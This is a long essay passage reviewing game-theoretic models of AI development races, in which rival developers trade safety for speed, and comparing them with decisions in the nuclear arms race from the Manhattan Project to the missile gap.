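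Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts this to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance adds about 0.008 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain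 is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut would be equal.

The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team still has an even chance of winning, so skimping on safety gives neither an advantage, but it halves each team's chance of a successful project from 50 to 25 per cent. In general, two uninformed teams choose a safety level of µ/(2*e*), or full safety if that is above 1. If enmity falls to 0.5 in this example, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears.

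If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best safety level is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, this is half the team's capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability is two-thirds on average, so its safety level averages one-third and the average risk is 67 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the laggard would have to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the lead is at least *e*, the leader can choose full safety.

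The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity or giving skill more weight makes every race in the model safer or leaves it equally safe. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about the weight of skill, which depends mostly on the technology, but could reduce enmity through joint projects or shared discoveries.

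More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

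### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are never more dangerous than informed teams. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and two teams that learn they are almost level each have a reason to fear being overtaken. But the paper's table shows that with µ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the race is safer when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own. The abstract's claim that the danger increases the more teams know is therefore too strong.

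*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A number, *m*, sets how decisive a small lead is. If a team's capability minus its safety is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to change the winner. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, telling rivals about each other's capabilities reduces the risk when *m* is below about 6 and increases it above that.

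Openness may be safest during early research, because success at that stage is often a matter of luck. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and spending rose sharply.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the race for long-range missiles to show how secrecy can be dangerous. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have slowed that race. But they chose this case and others to illustrate the model, so these cases aren't an independent test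 of it.

### Spending better safety on speed

If engineers make a dangerous technology safer, competitors may respond by using it more boldly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this with a model of two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A state has reason to wait because it can use the technology without risk once it has fully mastered it, but a rival may win first.

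In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low, one state is a step ahead, and the safer, well-understood version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk, both states can settle on waiting. They use the safer version only if the laggard catches up before the leader has mastered the technology. With the paper's other settings, the overall risk of disaster is about 4 per cent.

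Suppose researchers then cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent. Both states now use that version immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. If researchers cut the version's risk to 6 per cent, the overall risk would fall only to about 6 per cent, still higher than before the research began.

This doesn't mean that safety research is usually harmful. If the states were already using the most powerful version at every stage, making it safer would reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this is more likely when enmity is high. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait to share their results until they can make a technology much safer, or to work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. This advice is hard to follow because researchers would have to know in advance how much safer the technology must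 be to offset the states' bolder use of it.

### Does the winner take everything?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI will transform the world. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that this assumption could be wrong if several developers succeed at about the same time, or if spies, independent discovery or the spread of the technology prevent a monopoly. The United States kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years. A rival that expects to catch up soon has less to fear from losing the race, which amounts to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

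Competitors act on what they believe is at stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals have less reason to wait if finishing second would be very bad, even when a disaster would hurt winner and loser alike. In the paper, actors who think finishing second would be infinitely bad abandon their safeguards to go as fast as possible. That follows from their belief, but the belief is strange in a race that could kill everyone, because it implies that losing to a rival, however hostile, would be at least as bad as extinction.

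If disaster means extinction and losing means a somewhat weaker position in the world, *e* should be small. With *e* at 0.1 and µ at 1, two uninformed teams would choose full safety. But if both teams knew each other's capabilities, the risk would be about 10 per cent, because they would sometimes be almost level. Leaders may also judge the stakes differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

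In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to maximise safety. Catastrophe can be many times worse than defeat in this model. If it is ten times as bad as victory is good, a 15 per cent chance of it outweighs even a certain victory. When both states see the danger as high enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. When they see less danger, they may be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause too. When they are close rivals and fear defeat more than disaster, both race. The paper assumes that pausing removes the risk altogether, which makes a pause look better than it might be.

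### Does disaster strike everyone alike?

Sharing a disaster can make rivals more reckless, even though it may seem to give them a common interest in safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that loses is still exposed to the winner's mistakes. If a disaster instead hit only the winner and left the loser with half the value of a success, teams would have less to fear from losing and less reason to skimp on safety. In the first example, with two uninformed teams at full enmity, safety would settle at two-thirds instead of one-half, and the risk would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

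Some real dangers fall mostly on whoever takes the risk. An experimental aircraft, for instance, mostly endangers its own crew. In the AI race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a game for people and language models, the danger also falls on the winner alone. In each round, a company can advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and its unsafe moves raise its chance of a setback if it wins. Results from such a game may not carry over to a race that could kill everyone. Stafford and colleagues find that their own main results still hold when only the state that uses the technology suffers, but a state then no longer has to win quickly to protect itself from its rival's accidents.

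The losers of a race can also cause harm. If every competitor runs hazardous tests before anyone wins, the winner's caution can't protect the world from the others' tests. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states then take even less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### Rivals who can watch each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to its rival, whereas real competitors can watch each other and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good at any time. Advancing the technology raises profits but might cause a disaster that destroys both firms, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Past some point, a firm whose rival has stopped does better to stop too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point in any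 equilibrium, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will immediately do the same.

Both firms may race forever, making disaster certain, if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each suspects that its rival would never stop. Better monitoring can at first undermine an agreement to stop together. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first, though very fast detection solves this problem.

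AI companies can restart after a pause, so a model in which stopping is permanent may not describe them well. In the model in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms can either race or keep pace with that research. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, a firm would slow down even against a rival that always raced. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

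In one example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the rival will then slow down too. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it could make states bolder. The results differ because safety research here raises the level of technology that firms can use without any risk, so a firm that stays within that limit gives up less growth. Secrecy makes restraint harder because the longer a firm can hide a new system before deploying it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival finds out. The firms may therefore need to know about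 each other's internal systems as well as their products.

### What a lead is worth

A leader who is well ahead can use part of the lead for safety. Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a team ten months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team six months ahead of its rival then has a lead, Δ, of 0.6. If enmity is total and both teams know the size of the lead, the leading team's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. With a ten-month lead, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

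In the other models, a lead does not always make the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard will gamble on the technology it already has if enmity is high and that technology has a decent chance of working. The race would then be safer if the laggard caught up, because it could use a version it understood better. A laggard too far behind to win by gambling will wait, so the most dangerous gap is one that leaves the laggard desperate but still able to win. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

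Another reason a large lead can alarm rivals is that it might let a government dominate them as well as test its weapons carefully, and they can't be sure which it intends. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, although they leave war out of their own model. So a wider lead may increase enmity or even start a war. A leader could offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a leader that shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Whether the agreement can last depends on the size of the gap between them.

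### When changing the rivalry helps more than slowing down

In the earlier example, the leader had a six-month lead and a 40 per cent risk. If both teams worked at half speed, the lead would double to twelve months, but the time a rival could save by skimping on safety would also double, to twenty months, so the risk would still be 40 per cent. Halving the enmity between the teams would remove the risk. The risk would rise to 70 per cent if a third team joined the race three months behind the leader, or if a rule delayed only the leader by three months without making its system any safer.

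This example leaves out anything people learn about safety during a slowdown. Gan (2026) includes such learning in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and finds that speed then matters a great deal. The model covers the period from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If they keep racing but each must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance falls only to about 54 per cent.

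In this model, rivalry is dangerous largely because it makes the companies hurry. If the race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking away the prize for finishing first, before changing anything else, would remove more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk between the race and the common limit. If the chance is 25 per cent, it would remove 69 per cent. The share is smaller if the companies first start counting the full danger they create for each other, so these percentages make the division of blame look more precise than it is. The 75 per cent figure comes from a forecasting group's imagined scenario, and Gan does not present it as a forecast.

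Gan also finds that companies would slow down to the common pace if they all published every discovery immediately. This is consistent with the finding that close, well-informed rivals are dangerous. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still get ahead by skimping on safety, but nobody can get ahead if every discovery is shared at once. Real companies would publish late and keep some results to themselves, so they would get only part of this benefit.

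If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a limit on everyone. A slowdown is therefore most promising when it applies to all close rivals. If it applies only to the leader, the extra safety work has to be worth more than the lead that company gives up.

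## The nuclear arms race and its possible alternatives

Historians can study the nuclear arms race more closely than other technological races because both superpowers have opened many of their records. Four American choices did a lot to shape the race. The United States built the atomic bomb in wartime, used it before trying to place it under international control, went on to build the hydrogen bomb, and then hurried to deploy long-range missiles. With both the atomic bomb and the missiles, Americans thought they were racing against large enemy programmes that turned out to barely exist.

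### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Szilard was afraid that Hitler would be the first to exploit the discovery. He then did as much as anyone to start the American bomb programme. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project that followed cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

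Fear of Germany peaked among the American scientists in mid-1942, just as the project moved from research to building factories. Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before the first American bomb would be ready. He had no intelligence reports to support this. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. He was roughly right, but the Germans had concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons, so they kept only a small research programme.

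Belfield (*Are you really in a race?*, 2022) describes the Manhattan Project as a sprint based on a mistake. He says Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942. The historian Mark Walker puts the turning point a few months earlier, when the German army concluded that no bomb would be ready before the war ended. On either date, Germany was giving up on a bomb at about the time the United States committed to building one.

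An article from the Federation of American Scientists (1994) claims that German physicists quietly agreed to play down the prospect of a bomb so that they would not have to build one for Hitler. If so, a few scientists had remarkable control over one side of the race. Many historians doubt this claim. In conversations that the British secretly recorded in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, at first greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed.

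In 1941, the Americans could have continued with cheaper research while they waited for better intelligence. That would have been a gamble, because spies can rarely prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. By the end of 1943, the British had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not yet rely on this conclusion because it was based mostly on a lack of signs. In November 1944, an Allied team following the troops into Europe finally found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

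Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. One of his readers went further and said that even a possible Nazi monopoly justified the project. This seems correct. If a German monopoly would have been ten times as bad as an earlier arms race, and the project could have prevented it, a chance of more than one in ten that Germany was building a bomb would have justified starting. In 1941 few informed people would have put the chance lower.

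### Why the work continued

By late 1944, the original reason for the project had gone. Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes his shock in March 1944 when he heard Groves remark over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He stayed, but when he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

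Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than this. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that he was partly pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists in the project wanted to visit their former chief, a Communist, in Paris. The head of the British team therefore had a reason to remove non-British members, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. According to the abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account.

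Almost everyone else stayed, which matters more for the question of control than Rotblat's departure. He says the most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He could not try to persuade them, because the security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving.

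Rotblat's departure didn't noticeably slow the project. A mass resignation might have slowed it, but by December 1944 the US government had already built the main factories and Soviet spies had passed on a great deal of information. If the Americans had stopped then, they or another government could have finished the work quickly later. The end of the German threat came too late to prevent a nuclear race, although it left time to reconsider how to use the bomb and what to tell the Soviet Union.

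### The failure of international control

Some scientists were already trying to prevent that race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was ready, in the hope of an agreement. Both refused. In June 1945 seven scientists at Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

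The government decided to use the bomb on Japanese cities without such a demonstration. A panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reported that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Groves expected the American monopoly to last for up to twenty years. It lasted four, which was much closer to what the Chicago scientists had predicted.

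Advocates of a demonstration may have been too hopeful about what it could achieve. It would have shown Stalin, who already knew about the project from his spies, that the bomb worked. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, he set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. A successful demonstration might have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would have been reason enough to try it, but it probably would not have prevented the race.

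The American government then proposed international control. In March 1946 it published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which Oppenheimer had been the leading scientific adviser. The report concluded that inspections alone would not be enough, because a country with its own uranium mines and reactors could too easily use them to make bombs. It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

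The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before arranging the controls.

Each proposal put most of the risk on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan collapsed partway through, the Americans would know more about where to aim those bombs, and the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy without having a bomb of its own. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would destroy their bombs before they could check whether Stalin was building his own. Even a government that sincerely wanted international control therefore had good reason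 to reject the other side's proposal.

Probably neither government wanted international control very much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Belfield cites them on the United States' lack of interest and the historian John Lewis Gaddis on Stalin's distrust. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, according to the online post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

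The Soviet crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan, although the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* describes the arms race as following the plan's failure. An American president could have offered better terms, such as giving up some bombs early. But he could not have made Stalin accept inspectors, and Congress would probably have refused to disarm first. The two governments could have chosen a different race only by acting together.

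### A bomb built later, in peacetime

Belfield therefore asks what would have happened if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin's death in March 1953. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify such spending in peacetime. With different leaders in Moscow, international control might have been much more likely.

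A decade may be too long. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, although its scientists had learned a lot from the Manhattan Project. A large country starting from scratch in 1946 could plausibly have tested its first bomb in the early or mid-1950s. Belfield also says that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because of immense espionage. The historian David Holloway gives espionage a smaller role. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. But it would still have known from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which nobody would have known in Belfield's imagined history.

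It is harder to say whether the later bomb would have been safer. The wartime monopoly had some advantages. For four years only one country had nuclear weapons, and at first it had very few, so no nuclear exchange was possible. Later leaders also had the example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were bombed when no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, though the people who lived there suffered terribly.

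In a peacetime race, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union might all have approached the bomb at about the same time, without knowing how close the others were. Nuclear power stations could have given them a civilian reason to produce much of the material for bombs. Models of close races suggest that a small lead can be frightening when each side expects to be overtaken. Jet bombers would have been ready from the start, and long-range missiles would have been only a few years away. If nobody had yet seen a nuclear attack, a government might have first used the bomb in a crisis when both sides had dozens.

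Stalin's successors were easier to deal with, but they still disliked inspection, as their rejection of mutual aerial photography showed. A later bomb would therefore have improved the chances of an agreement, but it would also have made the first years more crowded and less predictable. Belfield's alternative might have been safer, but the evidence does not clearly show that it would have been. The case is stronger for a history in which the Americans built the bomb when they did but made different decisions afterwards.

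### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to such a decision. Herbert York, a physicist who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later studied the decision in detail. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Herbert York*, he recalls that people expected a Soviet bomb within a couple of years, but not then. Most atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and it took them four years and six weeks. Many politicians had forgotten this estimate or never heard it.

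Several physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted the United States to respond by building a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The atomic bomb released energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would also fuse light ones, and scientists expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) quotes the committee's secret report at length.

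The eight members who met in October 1949 were not against nuclear weapons in general. They recommended producing more uranium and plutonium, developing smaller weapons for the battlefield and testing the "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. They also thought that an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. York emphasises this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties.

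All eight members hoped that the world could avoid the Super. Six thought that the United States should renounce it unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to renounce it while inviting other countries to make the same pledge. The members knew that the Soviet Union might go ahead anyway, but they argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would still be enough to retaliate against a hydrogen bomb.

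Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviets would eventually build one. They believed that if the United States held back, it would become a second-class power at best and have to surrender at worst. On 31 January 1950, Truman sided with them. According to one participant, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

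### York's alternative worlds

York thought Truman did have a choice. He imagines that the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but follows the rest of the committee's advice, and that the Soviet Union ignores this example and carries on with its own programme. He compares the real world with two others, the "most probable alternative world" and the "worst plausible alternative world". The dates below come from his article.

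| Event | Actual world | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Large Soviet bomb with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

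The Soviet bomb of August 1953 was not a true superbomb. It used a large amount of fissile material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and its power was a few hundred kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Even without a superbomb, the United States would already have had an atomic bomb at least as powerful, so the Soviet Union would have caught up in the size of its largest bomb but not moved ahead.

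York expects that the test of August 1953 would have shocked the United States into a crash programme. If this had taken as long as the real one, the first American superbomb would have exploded in April 1956. York thinks it would probably have come sooner, because computers were much better by 1953 and the booster tests would have supplied experimental data. In the worst plausible case, the Americans would have tested a superbomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, since a country needs several years after its first test to build a large stock of weapons, and American factories could produce more than Soviet ones.

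In the more probable world, the Soviet superbomb also comes later. The real American test of November 1952, code-named Mike, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT and showed Soviet physicists that a much better design existed. York thinks its fallout may also have given them clues. Without the test, he expects they would have needed some years longer to build a superbomb, and the United States would have built one first.

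In York's best case, neither country builds a superbomb before Eisenhower and Khrushchev are both in power. They were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been, and might have agreed to stop. York puts the chance of this at much less than even, but thinks the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk. He concludes that people who feared following Oppenheimer's advice would have led to disaster were "almost surely wrong". In the preface to his book *The Advisors*, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes, he also argues that American policy sped up the arms race substantially more than national security required.

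York's argument is a convincing reply to people who thought waiting would leave the United States defenceless. It is less clear that waiting would have made humanity much safer. In both of his detailed alternatives, each superpower has the superbomb by 1958. The Americans get theirs about three years later than they really did, and unless relations improve in those years, the world faces the same danger later.

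The interim would have been only somewhat less destructive. The area a bomb's blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a ten-megaton bomb, with twenty times the energy of a 500-kiloton one, destroys about seven times as much area. That is a large difference, but a 500-kiloton bomb still has more than thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

York says less about weight, which may have mattered more. The 500-kiloton atomic bomb weighed nearly four tonnes. Later warheads based on the superbomb's design yielded about a megaton but weighed only around a quarter of a tonne, light enough for a fairly small missile to carry. In 1954 a committee under von Neumann recommended an urgent programme of long-range missiles, largely because it expected light hydrogen warheads. A delay of a few years in developing such warheads could have slowed the missile race too.

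### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

Evidence from the Soviet side mostly counts against York's best case. Holloway describes a Soviet effort well under way before Truman decided. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm began serious work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, and that year its youngest members came up with the main ideas for the bomb of August 1953. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter the Soviet government. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way.

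This is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would have copied an American renunciation. It weakens York's two main alternatives much less, because in both he assumes that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint. Even if Sakharov is right that the Soviet programme would have continued, York may be right that the United States would still have been safe.

York's delay of two or three years remains possible, but the Soviet evidence makes it less certain than he suggests. Soviet designers later said they had learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout, so one of his reasons for expecting a delay now looks weak. They also did not need the American design to build something larger. Soviet leaders ordered a more powerful version of the bomb tested in August 1953, and the designers abandoned it only when they found the superbomb's principle in 1954. Still, they knew by then that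 the Americans had made far bigger explosions, which was a reason to look for a better idea.

American politics may be a larger problem for his scenario, because Truman had some control over the start of the programme but much less over how long restraint would last. In both alternatives, the United States holds back from January 1950 until August 1953, but the Korean War began in June 1950 and China entered it that autumn. Truman had the legal power to say no in January, with support from his scientific advisers and most of the Atomic Energy Commission. He could hardly have guaranteed that Congress and the generals would accept the same answer a year later. If he had reversed his decision in the summer of 1950, the delay would have been about six months.

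### A test that could have waited

In 1952, a State Department panel under Oppenheimer suggested a more modest alternative, in which the United States would postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and propose that neither side carry one out. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, also argued for delay. The test, code-named Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, and Bush thought the next president should decide whether to hold it.

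The technology suited such an agreement unusually well. The General Advisory Committee had explained in 1949 that only a full test could show whether a superbomb would work, and Fermi and Rabi had added that other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. Under a ban, the two sides would not have needed to inspect each other's laboratories, because neither could have relied on a superbomb without a test that the other would notice. This would have avoided much of the difficulty that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

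Truman's advisers rejected the proposal and the test went ahead. They doubted that Stalin would agree, and he may well have refused or used the time to prepare. But asking would have risked little. By York's dates, a six-month delay would have left the Americans well ahead, and Stalin died within that time. Postponing the test may have offered more benefit for its risk than any other choice American leaders really had between 1939 and 1961. The president would only have had to wait a few months, although even a successful offer would not have removed existing atomic bombs.

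### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the United States would soon be vulnerable. According to Belfield, the Air Force and the CIA came to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. If these destroyed the American bombers on the ground, the United States could not retaliate.

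Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, was among those who believed it. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and a colleague did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles in 1961. An estimate from September of that year, since declassified, gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than several hundred.

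The alternative was to build missiles more slowly until the evidence improved. This was easier than it had been with Germany, because American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found few signs of deployment. Eisenhower doubted that there was a Soviet lead in missiles, and the Army and Navy disputed the Air Force's figures. But the government kept the photographs secret, so its critics could keep claiming that the lead existed. Belfield thinks the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years.

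Slower deployment would probably have been safer in some ways. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for a shortage of long-range ones, and a smaller American lead would have given him less reason to. Belfield also blames the way Washington revealed its lead. In October 1961 a senior official announced that the United States was far ahead, and Belfield presents the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of the Soviet response. That link is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech.

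Belfield's claim that the build-up mainly increased existential risk is also too simple. Some of the new missiles went into submarines and underground silos, where a surprise attack could not easily destroy them. A president with such missiles has less need to launch on the first warning than one who depends on bombers parked in the open. The safest course might have been to build these protected missiles at a steady pace and buy far fewer in total.

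Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen two cases in which fear was mistaken. He also mentions others. In the mid-1950s Americans feared a "bomber gap" and built more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 30 of the type that worried them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States was still making biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. But Belfield also gives an example in which people underestimated a rival, noting that some Americans had expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade. He replied to the objection that he meant the essay as a warning and had not tried to measure which error is more common. A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also acknowledges that not all such sprints are mistaken.

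He advises checking that a rival is really racing before joining in. The missile gap suggests that this check is necessary but may not be enough. After 1961 the American government knew it was well ahead, but it still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Air Force wanted even more, factories and jobs depended on the programme, and President Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then President Johnson, said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had known since 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it intended to build, and he had planned for a larger force.

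## The argument that the path of technology is fixed

In both of York's detailed alternatives, the two superpowers still get hydrogen bombs, and Truman's decision affects only when. Technological determinists think the same is true of technology in general. They believe that nature and existing inventions determine what people can build next, and that somebody eventually builds it.

Some writers use "technological determinism" for a different claim. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, defines it as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. Someone could accept this and still think that people choose which technologies to build. For example, the steam engine may have created the factory system even if nobody had to build steam engines. Whether anyone can control a race depends on whether the path of technology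 itself is fixed.

### Ellul, Heilbroner, Winner and Hughes

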